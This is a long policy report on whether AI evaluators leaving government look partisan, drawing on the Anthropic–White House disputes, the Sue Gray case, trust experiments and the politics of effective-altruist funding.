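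Amodei's own remarks are another possible reason Anthropic looks partisan. Before the 2024 election he called Trump a "feudal warlord," according to the Wall Street Journal profile that Crouse summarized. He also did not attend a White House dinner for technology executives in September 2025, though that is weak evidence, since Jensen Huang of Nvidia did not attend either. The Information contrasted Anthropic's cooler manner with other technology leaders' flattery. When a chief executive has insulted the president, observers have a reason to expect partisanship before they look at the company's staff list, and they interpret the list with that expectation.

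It is hard to find a company that fought the White House over regulation without hiring any Biden officials, so nobody can say exactly how much harm the hires added. Most likely, they did little harm alone and considerably more at a company that officials already distrusted. A departing evaluator's government record could therefore look ordinary if she joined OpenAI but partisan if she joined Anthropic, because of quarrels she had no part in.

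### Hiring from the other party

Anthropic tried to look less partisan in February 2026 by adding Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board. The Daily Wire reported that the company cited his appointment when asked about its Biden administration alumni.

The appointment didn't prevent the next dispute. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and two days later Sacks published his post about the Biden staffers. The appointment was so recent that it may not have had time to change anything, so the following months are a fairer test.

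Axios' *They screwed us* reported that the White House had led a thaw in relations with Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute. One official said some colleagues had argued for giving the company a chance. But in June 2026, Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary that people could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable. The government imposed export controls the next night, and Anthropic took the models offline. Officials accused the company of dismissing the problem. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

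Party came up even in this technical dispute. Anthropic brought in an outside cybersecurity expert whom the administration viewed as a "radical Democrat," according to Axios. Liddell had joined the board four months earlier, but officials were evidently still sorting people by party and read the choice of expert as a political statement.

It is hard to credit Liddell with the thaw or blame him for its end, because the critics' roles were changing too. By mid-June Sacks had stepped back from daily involvement and Krishnan was preparing to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed the letter that set off the June confrontation. Relations could have improved because a critic left, or worsened because of a security problem, regardless of who sat on Anthropic's board.

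OpenAI also hired from the Trump administration that month. It chose Dean Ball to lead a new policy team. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, described him as the architect of Trump's AI Action Plan. Ball had also made the conservative case for keeping the AI Safety Institute. But OpenAI had drawn less of this criticism before he arrived, so his appointment can't explain the difference. A former Trump official also doesn't necessarily speak for the administration's current officials. During the Pentagon dispute, Ball had told The Daily Wire that he was very sympathetic to Anthropic's caution.

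Bayes' rule helps explain why this remedy is weak. Take an observer who is 67% sure that a company favors Democrats. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of neutral companies in trouble with a Republican White House would appoint a prominent Republican, and that 70% of Democratic-leaning ones would do the same because they need access. The appointment then lowers the observer's estimate only to 61%. Better evidence would be a Republican hired before the trouble began, or one who ran the company's dealings with government. Anthropic had the chance to make such an appointment in June 2025. It has since announced that its first chief global affairs officer will be Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who worked in Obama's White House.

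Political balance at the company also does little to keep an individual from being seen as partisan. An evaluator who left government for Anthropic can cite Liddell's board seat as evidence that Republicans are welcome there, but it is no evidence of her own politics or of how she ran her tests.

### Sue Gray and the inquiry she had already finished

Sue Gray, a senior British official, had been a civil servant for about 40 years, under governments of both main parties. In 2022 she led the "Partygate" investigation into gatherings in Downing Street during Covid lockdowns, and some allies of Boris Johnson, then the Conservative prime minister, blamed her report for his downfall. On March 2, 2023 she resigned to become chief of staff to Keir Starmer, the leader of the Labour opposition. Critics then attacked work she had already completed.

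The reaction to Sue Gray's move to Labour was immediate. Jacob Rees-Mogg, a former Conservative minister, tweeted that her report "now looks like a left wing stitch up" (Grünewald, 2023, *Weaponising Sue Gray's Labour affiliation will not end well for the Tories*). Boris Johnson found it "surreal" that a parliamentary committee investigating whether he had misled Parliament would rely on evidence she had gathered (Civil Service World, *Watchdog says 'no evidence' Sue Gray broke rules*).

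Rees-Mogg's word "now" is the weak point in the argument, because the report had not changed since its publication in May 2022. Gray told the watchdog that reviews such moves that Starmer first raised the idea of a job in late October 2022, five months after she had finished the report. In November she applied unsuccessfully for the top post at the Department for International Trade, which suggests that she had not yet decided to leave the civil service. She could not have slanted the report to earn an offer that nobody had made, though she could in principle have favored Labour all along.

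The watchdog, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, also stated in its *Advice letter* that nobody had supplied evidence that her impartiality was impaired while she was in office. It did see a risk to the *perceived* impartiality of the civil service, which would be greater if she started the job immediately. It therefore advised her to wait six months, twice the standard period, and rejected anything longer as disproportionate.

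Simon Case, the head of the civil service, told Parliament's Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee in July that ministers and officials had also produced no evidence of party bias in Gray's advice (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He noted that the dates did not fit Johnson's theory that the investigation had been politically motivated. Nor did the criticism come from the whole Conservative Party. The Independent reported that a Conservative cabinet minister had already said there was "no reason to believe" Gray had been partial.

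An internal government process did find that Gray had "prima facie" (on first appearance) broken the civil service code by failing to declare her contacts with Labour, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023). Gray had declined to take part, and her union complained about the process and the lack of an appeal. But the undeclared contact gave her critics real grounds for criticism. Case told the committee that an official who reports an approach and turns it down suffers no damage to her career, and that if she is considering it, her managers can take steps to limit any conflict.

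Case thought Gray's move differed from earlier ones because she was so senior and because so little time separated her government job from the political one. By those standards, Kelly's move to Anthropic a month after she left the institute would also attract attention, although a company is a much less partisan destination than a party leader's office. A six-month gap might have helped her reputation. For a junior evaluator who has just lost her salary, such a gap would be expensive, and the people it was meant to reassure may not notice it.

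Case acknowledged that the news had caused "quite a lot of shock" among ministers and civil servants, but he did not think it had ultimately undermined confidence in the civil service. He had an obvious interest in saying so. The Institute for Government's *Civil service politicisation is the wrong answer to the wrong question* likewise called the episode one official's career move and rejected it as evidence of a growing wave of politicized civil servants.

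There is less polling than commentary. Ipsos' *Majority of Britons think Boris Johnson's government is doing badly* reports a survey of 1,025 adults from May 2022, just after the report came out and long before the job offer. It found that 54% were confident that Gray's findings were independent and 37% were not. Those doubts came before her move, so the move can't explain all of the later distrust.

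No pollster seems to have asked the same question again after Gray resigned. The day after her resignation, YouGov (2023) asked 3,181 adults whether it was appropriate for senior civil servants to go and work for a political party. Responses were split among five answers, none chosen by more than 35%. In a YouGov poll three weeks later, respondents apparently thought by 66% to 19% that the parliamentary committee had been right to open its investigation of Johnson. In another in June, they seem to have thought by 47% to 20% that he had received a fair hearing, with the rest unsure. Johnson's attempt to discredit the committee through Gray had evidently not persuaded most people. But these questions were about the committee, and people could support its investigation while trusting Gray less than they had the year before.

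## Whether visible politics lowers trust in experts

Experiments can measure how much trust an expert loses by appearing partisan, which the polls on Sue Gray's move can't do. Researchers describe the same expert to randomly chosen groups of people, add a sign of party allegiance to some of the descriptions, and compare the trust ratings. Several teams have done this with scientists, journals, professional associations and retired military officers. Most found that people trusted the expert less when the description included such a sign, and that supporters of the other party accounted for most of the loss.

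### Scientists who post about politics

In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025) showed 1,704 American adults five invented scientists each. Every profile gave the scientist's gender, field, seniority and university, followed by a Twitter biography and a real tweet that made the scientist look like a strong or moderate Democrat, politically neutral, or a moderate or strong Republican. Participants rated each scientist's credibility from 0 to 10 and said how willing they were to read an opinion piece by someone similar. They knew they would later receive a piece by a real scientist who matched their preferences, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

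On average, participants found the neutral scientist the most credible, and the stronger a scientist's political posts were, the less credible that scientist seemed. But the effect depended heavily on the participant's own party. The table shows how credible each scientist seemed compared with the neutral one.

| Scientist's apparent politics | All readers | Democratic readers | Republican readers |
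|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | About the same as neutral | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | About the same as neutral | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

Republican readers slightly preferred a moderate Republican scientist to a neutral one, and were 12% more willing to read the Republican's opinions. Democratic readers made little distinction between neutral and Democratic scientists. The large penalty for strongly Republican scientists may be partly due to the tweets, which differed in topic as well as party. But the overall pattern was almost unchanged in a second sample of 2,000 people, and Alabrese and colleagues reported it again in a later version of the paper with 4,000 participants.

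They also tested 135 journalists from several countries, using the biographies without the tweets. Although judging sources is part of their job, the journalists reacted to party much as the public did. They rated a strong Republican scientist 33% less credible than a neutral one and were 40% less willing to feature the scientist in a newsletter. They rated a strong Democrat 5% less credible, a difference too small to rule out chance. The gap between the parties is probably because 62% of the journalists were liberal. Conservative journalists rated Democratic scientists 18% to 28% lower, depending on the question.

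Another of their tests comes closer to an evaluator's situation, because it tests the effect of an expert's subject separately from that of the expert's label. Each participant saw one economist, who posted either about economic theory or about research showing that certain policies harmed migrants' health. Republican participants found the economist who posted about migrants' health 12% less credible, although nothing in the profile indicated a party. When the biography also said "advocate for equality," credibility fell by another 5%. When it said "proud patriot" instead, credibility recovered by 5%.

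For Republican readers, then, the topic reduced trust more than the label did. A new employer is also a line in a biography, so the 5% figure may be a better guide to the effect of a job move than the 26% penalty for a strong Democrat. If so, an evaluator who studies a subject Republicans already distrust would face most of their distrust before she changes jobs.

Experts may overestimate how much trust they lose by speaking publicly about politics. Alabrese and colleagues told 128 scientists how much the public trusted scientists who kept quiet about politics, then asked them to guess the figure for scientists who spoke up. They predicted a loss of 30%, but the measured loss was 16.6%. An official could likewise overestimate how much a job at an opposition-aligned organization would hurt her reputation, and turn down useful work as a result.

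### When an institution takes sides

People may judge an organization differently from an individual. *Politicization Undermines Trust in Institutions, Even Among the Ideologically Aligned Public* (Clark, Isch and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 5,925 American adults. It came out as a preprint in September 2023 and does not seem to have appeared in a journal since.

In the first study, 621 people rated a selection of 40 institutions, from Congress to toll booth workers. They estimated how many liberals and conservatives worked in each institution, how much political values affected its work, and how trustworthy it was. Institutions whose work seemed more political tended to be trusted less, with a correlation of −0.76, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The estimated balance of liberals and conservatives was almost unrelated to trust.

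That is fairly good news for a testing center whose staff lean toward one party, because it suggests that people mind the staff's politics less than they mind politics affecting the work. But a survey like this can't show whether people first lost trust in an institution or first came to believe that politics affects its work. Someone who already distrusts Congress or the press will probably also say that politics affects its work.

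In two of their experiments, Clark and colleagues tried to test whether politicization causes distrust by changing how political an institution looked. They told participants that a real body, such as an association of professors or police officers, either welcomed its members' shared politics or was working to keep politics out of its decisions. Neither message did much to change how political participants thought the body was. Clark and colleagues suspect that people had already made up their minds about professors and police.

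They had more success with an invented group of park rangers, whom the public regards as trustworthy and politically balanced. Some participants read that the group had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020, some read that it had endorsed Donald Trump, and some read nothing about an endorsement. The endorsements accounted for about 30% of the variation in how much people trusted the group and would defer to it, a very large effect for one sentence of information.

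Even people who agreed with the endorsement reacted badly. Participants voted on which of three organizations should receive $100. Among Trump supporters, 72.5% chose the rangers when there was no endorsement, 54.1% when the rangers had endorsed Trump, and 33.3% when they had endorsed Biden. Biden supporters' votes fell from 63.5% to 52.3% after a Biden endorsement and to 12.6% after a Trump one. (The preprint also gives percentages for all participants together, but those for the Trump endorsement add up to more than 100%, so the figures for each group of supporters are safer.)

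The last experiment tested a milder political signal than an endorsement. A fictional society of economics professors invited a former governor to speak at its annual meeting, and its advisory board then discussed how Democratic or Republican values should shape its research. Trust fell among most liberals and most conservatives, including those who shared the governor's politics.

Other participants read that the society had invited an advocate of political neutrality and was funding projects to keep politics out of research. They thought the society was less political than the control group did, but they didn't trust it more. If that holds for government offices, a testing center that loses trust by looking partisan may not regain it by announcing that it is neutral.

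Clark and colleagues' finding that even allies lose trust conflicts with Alabrese and colleagues' results, in which Republicans slightly preferred a moderate Republican. The difference may be that people don't expect park rangers to endorse a presidential candidate, so even the candidate's supporters may wonder why they are doing it, while people may expect academics to be political. Of the nearly 98,000 American academics whose Twitter accounts Alabrese and colleagues examined, 44% had taken a political position there between 2016 and 2022, compared with 7% of ordinary users.

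The disagreement matters less than it might seem to whether a rebuilt office would last. Both teams found clear losses of trust among people on the other political side, whose support the office would need, and neither found a gain among allies large enough to offset those losses.

### From one expert to the whole field

The worry about departing officials is largely that their moves will also damage the reputations of the colleagues they leave behind. An evaluator can accept some damage to her own reputation, but her former colleagues at the testing center had no say in where she went.

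Clark and colleagues found spillover in both of their successful experiments. When the invented rangers endorsed a candidate, people generally trusted all park rangers less, though the drop was not quite statistically significant for the Biden endorsement. The invented economics society hurt the reputation of economists in general.

Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, measured the same thing with a real endorsement, the scientific journal *Nature*'s backing of Biden in October 2020. In the summer of 2021, Zhang showed half of 4,260 American adults a summary of the endorsement, while the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Both groups then answered questions about their trust in *Nature* and in American scientists.

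The endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust that *Nature* was well informed and unbiased, by 0.85 and 0.63 standard deviations respectively. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and by the usual rule of thumb, 0.8 is a large effect and 0.2 a small one. Biden supporters' trust rose only slightly. Trump supporters also became less trusting of American scientists in general, by 0.13 standard deviations on whether they were well informed and 0.16 on whether they were unbiased.

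People also acted on their distrust. While the Delta variant was spreading fast, Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had not read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 23% of those who had.

A newer paper, *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science* (2026), supports the finding about scientists in general. It reports three experiments with 6,281 participants on journals' interventions in the 2020 and 2024 elections. Trust in science fell, mainly among moderates and conservatives. The drop among moderates matters because theirs is the support that an office backed by both parties would most hope to keep.

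Retired military officers are a closer match for departing officials, because they have left government but the public still associates them with their old institution. In *Danger Close*, a Stanford doctoral dissertation, Robinson (2018) gave 1,038 people a profile of a retired senior commander. His combat tours, commands and degrees were the same in every version, but what he did after retiring varied. In the neutral version, he did historical research, sat on a nonpartisan research council and endorsed nobody. In the two partisan versions, he appeared on cable news, joined a Democratic or Republican campaign as a national security adviser, and publicly took sides on the administration's policies.

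Republicans found the officer who worked with Democrats 19.9% less credible than the neutral one. Democrats found the officer who worked with Republicans 17.0% less credible, and the one who worked with Democrats 6.8% more credible. Republicans also rated the expertise of the officer who worked with Democrats, meaning his experience and knowledge, 17.2% lower than the neutral officer's, although their military records were identical. If people treat evaluators the same way, a partisan job could make them doubt an evaluator's technical competence as well as her fairness.

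The officer's politics also affected how credible people found the military as a whole. The table compares the military's loss of credibility with the officer's, and makes the same comparison for *Nature*. Both comparisons are among people who supported the other party or candidate.

| Study and measure | Loss for the source | Loss for the wider group | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
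| Zhang: being informed | *Nature*, 0.85 standard deviations | US scientists, 0.13 | 15% |
| Zhang: being unbiased | *Nature*, 0.63 standard deviations | US scientists, 0.16 | 25% |
| Robinson: Republicans on a Democratic adviser | The officer, 19.9% | The military, 5.5% | 28% |
| Robinson: Democrats on a Republican adviser | The officer, 17.0% | The military, 5.2% | 31% |

So the wider group lost between about a seventh and a third as much trust as the person or journal that took sides. One profile or article caused only a modest loss, but it also affected colleagues who had not taken sides.

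An earlier experiment found no loss of confidence. In *Military Campaigns*, Golby, Dropp and Feaver (2012) surveyed 2,517 registered voters and told some of them that most members of the military and veterans supported Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. Of those told this, 77% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, the same share as among those not told. The endorsements did make people 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to describe most members of the military in negative terms such as "violent" or "racist".

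This result is weaker evidence against spillover than it looks. Golby and colleagues told respondents about a general preference among soldiers and veterans, not about a named officer who had chosen to campaign. They also reported confidence for all respondents combined, so a gain among one party's supporters could have hidden a loss among the other's. Robinson found this kind of split in his experiment, where the average effect on the military was only 1.6% to 2.8%.

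Spillover depends on people thinking that a former insider still speaks for the institution. According to Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about current events, about 60% of the American public thought that retired officers' views closely or somewhat closely reflected those of officers on active duty. Among civilians who followed military news closely, almost 80% thought so. The few congressional aides who follow the testing center may therefore be especially likely to assume that a former evaluator speaks for it.

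### Fields that already have a label

Zhang asked participants beforehand whether they thought *Nature* had endorsed anyone in 2020, to test whether a partisan signal does less damage when people expect it. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who had been sure it had happened, presumably because the second group had already lowered their opinion of the journal.

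Participants in Clark and colleagues' first survey saw scientists as somewhat liberal. On a scale from 0 (nearly everyone in the group is liberal) to 100 (nearly everyone is conservative), they put scientists at 37, professors at 31 and economists almost exactly in the middle. Alabrese and colleagues, citing a 2024 study of political stereotypes by Altenmüller, Wingen and Schulte, suggest that perceived political bias may be a key reason conservatives distrust scientists.

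Schulman, Druckman and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* that overall trust had been high and stable for half a century, while trust among Democrats and Republicans had diverged. In the 1970s, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to have a great deal of confidence in scientists, according to a summary from the Harvard Kennedy School. Democrats now trust scientists much more than Republicans do.

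Zhang's figures give some idea of how much one more political act adds to an existing divide. Among people who had not read about the endorsement, Trump supporters already rated scientists' impartiality 0.94 standard deviations lower than Biden supporters did. Reading about it lowered Trump supporters' ratings by a further 0.16 standard deviations, about a sixth of that gap.

If Dean Ball is right about the AI Safety Institute's early reputation in Washington, the departures probably changed fewer minds there than departures from a neutral-looking office would have. But most of the public has no fixed opinion of the testing center. For them it may be more like the invented park rangers, and a prominent political story could quickly make it look partisan.

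Among Democrats and independents in Golby and colleagues' survey, 60% of those who heard that the military supported Romney thought that most of its members belonged to a party, compared with 52% of those who heard that it supported Obama. This small difference suggests that a departing evaluator who made an unexpected move to a Republican-leaning group could slightly weaken a Democratic label.

### How well the experiments fit a job move

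None of these experiments changed only a former official's employer. Robinson came closest, but he changed the officer's television appearances, campaign work and policy statements together, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the officer's new role. If the television appearances and policy statements caused some of the loss of trust, Robinson's estimates are too high for an official who only changes jobs.

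A stated opinion is also a stronger sign of party than a job. An officer who joins a campaign has publicly chosen a side, whereas an evaluator may have taken the job because they needed work. This is probably the largest difference between the experiments and real departures, and it too makes the experiments overestimate the harm. Milder signs had smaller effects in Alabrese and colleagues' data. Zhang mentions an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues in which scientists who advocated climate policies lost little or no credibility, although Alabrese and colleagues note that support for nuclear power was an exception. The overestimate would be smaller for a former official who joined an openly Democratic group, because that is much more like joining a campaign.

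The experiments compare a political expert with a perfectly neutral one, but a departing evaluator may not have a neutral option. In Clark and colleagues' survey, think tanks scored 2.9 out of 6 for trust, compared with 3.7 for professors. But Facebook, the only big technology company on the list, came last with 1.7, and participants thought politics affected its work more than it affected think tanks' work. They did not rate AI companies. If people see AI developers as they see Facebook, an evaluator who joined one would look little more impartial than one who joined a think tank. Comparing the think tank evaluator with a neutral expert would then exaggerate how much trust she loses by taking the job.

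Participants in an experiment read whatever the researchers give them, but real voters will almost never hear that an evaluator has changed jobs. The experiments therefore greatly overestimate the total effect on the general public. They could underestimate the effect on people who follow AI policy, who might see a new headline about Biden officials every month, because each participant saw a political cue only once or a few times. Zhang's participants answered their questions straight away, so it is unclear whether their distrust lasted a week.

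Legislators and appointing officials will mostly decide the testing center's future, and none of these researchers tested them. Officials can find out more than survey participants can. A staff member who calls a former evaluator's old supervisor may learn that she ran careful tests and lost her post through no fault of her own, which would reduce the penalty. But officials are usually more committed to a party than the average voter. They also pay closer attention, and people who did so were more likely to confuse retired officers with serving ones. For Republican officials who already distrust the center, the surveys probably underestimate the reaction. For Democrats choosing whom to rehire, the surveys suggest no penalty or a small advantage, except in Clark and colleagues' experiments.

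Spillover could be worse for the center than for science or the military because the center is small. There are so many scientists and soldiers that one of them is weak evidence about the rest. A small office has few well-known people, so outsiders may be able to name only its former director. Zhang warned that *Nature*'s effect on scientists generally might depend on its fame as an example of science. By the same reasoning, Elizabeth Kelly's move to Anthropic would affect the institute's reputation more than a junior evaluator's move would.

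People who trust an expert less do not always reject her findings. Zhang showed participants a statement about the scientific consensus on climate change, attributed it to *Nature*, and reminded one group of the endorsement. Trump supporters who saw the reminder were not significantly less likely to accept the statement. But most Americans have had years to form an opinion on climate change, and few have one on whether a particular AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. People have to rely more on the source when a technical question is unfamiliar, so a loss of trust could matter more for AI testing than it did in Zhang's study. No one has tested whether a later job also makes people doubt work the expert finished years before, as Sue Gray's critics doubted hers.

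As a rough estimate of the damage to the center, suppose that an evaluator's job move lowers her credibility among Republicans by between 5%, as the line in the economist's biography did, and 16%, as a moderate Democrat's posts did. If 15% to 31% of that loss spills over to the center, its credibility falls by about 1% to 5% among Republicans who hear about the move. This combines results from different studies and measures, so it indicates only the scale. The loss would probably be higher for a former director or for several prominent people making the same move, and close to zero for a junior evaluator whose new job nobody outside the field hears about.

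## How effective-altruist funding became a political label

A think tank run by former Biden officials has a party tie that anyone can find on its staff page, but a nonprofit that depends on effective-altruist grants usually has no such tie. An evaluator who joins the nonprofit will look partisan only to people who know who funds it and connect that donor with a party. When Politico investigated this funding in 2023, the critics it quoted objected to the donor's priorities and its links to AI companies, not to any party tie.

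### Horizon's fellows in Washington

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that recruits people who understand technology and pays them while they work for a host office. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows.

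Both Democratic and Republican congressional offices had Horizon fellows. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer's three main lieutenants on AI legislation were Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, later counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. According to its article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, also recruited from Horizon.

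Two of the four critics Bordelon quoted wanted Washington to address the harms AI was already causing, and the other two worried about conflicts of interest and disclosure. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She also feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for a licensing system that only a few companies could afford, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had financial links to Dustin Moskovitz. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, objected to fellows working on any issue in which their funder had a policy interest.

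Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active part in selecting, training or placing the fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct them to particular offices. But in a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy had written that the fellowship would consider people who "share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks." In the same document, it promised ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview.

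The closest thing to evidence of a donor's agenda is an email from April 2023. Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, sent a network of policy groups a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, which he claimed to have shared with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep his name off the public internet. Open Philanthropy gave RAND a large grant for AI research that same month. RAND said the plan was not final and that no funder could influence its conclusions. The email is good evidence that someone at a grantee was quietly promoting a policy many effective altruists liked, but it does not show that the donor asked him to.

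### Ted Cruz's letters

In July 2024 Ted Cruz, then the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked how agencies had met the deadlines in Biden's executive order on AI after hiring only 150 people for AI jobs. He suspected they were using the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to borrow staff paid by outside organizations. Axios obtained his letters to the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Transportation.

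Cruz had found a real gap in disclosure, because agencies do not have to report these assignments to the government's human resources office and outsiders cannot easily count them. In the Senate Commerce Committee letter, he asked the Commerce Department for the name, title and duties of every borrowed worker and a copy of each agreement. Such a list would have settled much of the argument about who was paying whom.

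Cruz also drew a conclusion before he had the answers. Citing a New York Post article, he wrote that Moskovitz was paying for fellows at the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. From this and an earlier case involving Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, Cruz concluded that "large AI technology companies" were shaping Biden's policy from the inside. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* described the borrowed staff as "Big Tech AI employees." But ordinary companies cannot lend staff under the act, and Moskovitz gives as a private donor. The facts did support a narrower complaint, that an investor in Anthropic was funding a charity that paid people to work on AI policy.

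In his letters, Cruz also grouped together two camps that disagreed with each other, and portrayed both as outsiders working for Biden. He criticized Schmidt for funding White House work on algorithmic discrimination, and Moskovitz for funding the spread of effective altruism. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, belonged to the first camp and had told Bordelon that the second was peddling "speculative science fiction."

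This was probably where the funding began to look Democratic. Horizon's first fellows started when Biden was president, so those who went to federal agencies had to work for a Democratic administration, whatever their own politics. Congress was a better test of partisanship because fellows could work for either party there, and some worked for each. The Senate Commerce Committee had itself taken a Horizon fellow and later hired that person full time, though it is unclear whether the fellow worked for its Democrats or its Republicans.

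Later that year Cruz asked the attorney general to investigate whether foreign groups trying to influence American AI policy should have registered as foreign agents. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, he singled out the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit.

### Who paid Ben Buchanan

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published details from government documents about two of Biden's AI advisers. Jason Matheny was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy. He held senior posts in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. While there, he used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Ben Buchanan, a former CSET colleague.

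The documents showed that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and that the federal government reimbursed the university every month. So taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, covered the cost of his White House work. His case differs from a Horizon fellow's, although both could appear in the same article about donors paying for government staff.

| Case | Who paid whom | What critics inferred |
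|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellows | Open Philanthropy funded Horizon, which paid the fellows | The donor was steering Congress toward its own priorities |
| Ben Buchanan | Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million from 2019 to 2021; Georgetown paid his salary, and the government reimbursed it | People close to an Anthropic investor made policy that Anthropic wanted |
| RAND | Open Philanthropy gave it $15.5 million in April and May 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity | RAND's advice on licensing reflected its donor's views |

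The payments in the middle column are well documented. The inferences in the right column need more evidence, such as an instruction from the donor or an adviser who changed position after a grant, and neither the Examiner nor Politico reported anything like that. Stretton's objection about conflicts of interest holds even if no donor gave an order, because conflict rules exist partly so that nobody has to prove motive.

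The Washington Examiner linked Buchanan to Anthropic through export controls. He helped design Biden's restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and in a 2025 letter Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them. Buchanan had left the White House by then, so the letter shows only that the company liked the policy. Some Republicans wanted tight controls too. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks of Indiana introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for top chips. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, so a skeptic could see the same influence behind his bill. The Examiner asked his office whether the fellow had helped shape it and got no reply.

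Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also noted that Trump had used the same law. The Examiner acknowledged that ties to CSET didn't prove its donors were dictating anyone's opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

If so, much of what looks like donor control is a selection effect, meaning that the people who were funded already held these views. Buchanan may have favored chip controls all along, and Open Philanthropy may have funded CSET because it liked the work of people like him. The money would still matter, because it gives some people the time and position to be heard while others who know as much remain unfunded. But it would be wrong to treat an evaluator's test results as the donor's opinion just because the donor later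 pays her salary.

By 2026 critics were using the funding as evidence of party allegiance. In March, the Washington Examiner ran a headline about organizations with "strong ties to the Left" influencing AI policy in a deeply Republican state. In September, Crozier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that Anthropic's allies backed groups that warned about AI's possible harms. Readers could easily mistake a grant from an ally for a payment from Anthropic itself.

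Four days later, the Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared AI safety experts to the people who once advised social media companies on disinformation, and described both groups as "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts." The foundation campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry. One of the paper's examples was METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A former government evaluator might well look for work there.

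### The money behind the Democratic label

In October 2025, while David Sacks was attacking Anthropic, his White House colleague Sriram Krishnan argued that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had traditionally been allied with the left and were angry about losing influence, Fortune reported. There is a good deal of evidence for the alliance with the left, and most of it concerns one donor.

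Moskovitz gave $38 million in 2024 to Future Forward, a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*, published in September 2025. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give money to candidates. Accounts of the campaign's finance reports confirm most of that amount. Fortune (2024) reported a $3 million gift from him in September, and Fortune (2024) then reported another $25 million from the first 16 days of October. The other $10 million would have to come from other reporting periods, which is plausible because the campaign finance tracker OpenSecrets put his total political giving for the 2024 election at $50.7 million.

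The group, which files as FF PAC, received $532.3 million in 2024 up to November 25, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2024). If the $38 million figure is right, Moskovitz supplied about 7% of that. He was the ninth-largest donor of the 2024 election, and OpenSecrets classed only two of the top ten as solidly Democratic or liberal, according to Newser's *The Top 10 Donors in the 2024 Election* (2025). Republicans who consider him a major Democratic funder are correct.

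The Washington Examiner's larger figure, $174 million, is much harder to check. It covers gifts to Democrats by Anthropic's chief executive, board members and investors in "recent election cycles." The Examiner did not itemize the total, and the gifts it named add up to about $64 million.

| Donor | Link to Anthropic | Gifts to Democrats named by the Examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | Early investor | $38 million |
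| Reed Hastings | Board member since May 2025 | More than $20 million |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Invested $500 million in 2021 | $5.6 million |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | More than $214,000 |
| Eric Schmidt | Early investor | No amount given |
| Everyone and everything else | Not itemized | About $110 million |

Federal filings list gifts by donor and recipient, not by the company a donor backs, so reproducing the $174 million would require the Examiner's list of names and the years it covered. Moskovitz may account for much of the missing money. Fortune (2024) reported in late September that he had given Democrats more than $55 million over four years. With the $25 million gift in October, his giving alone could come to $80 million, nearly half of the Examiner's total.

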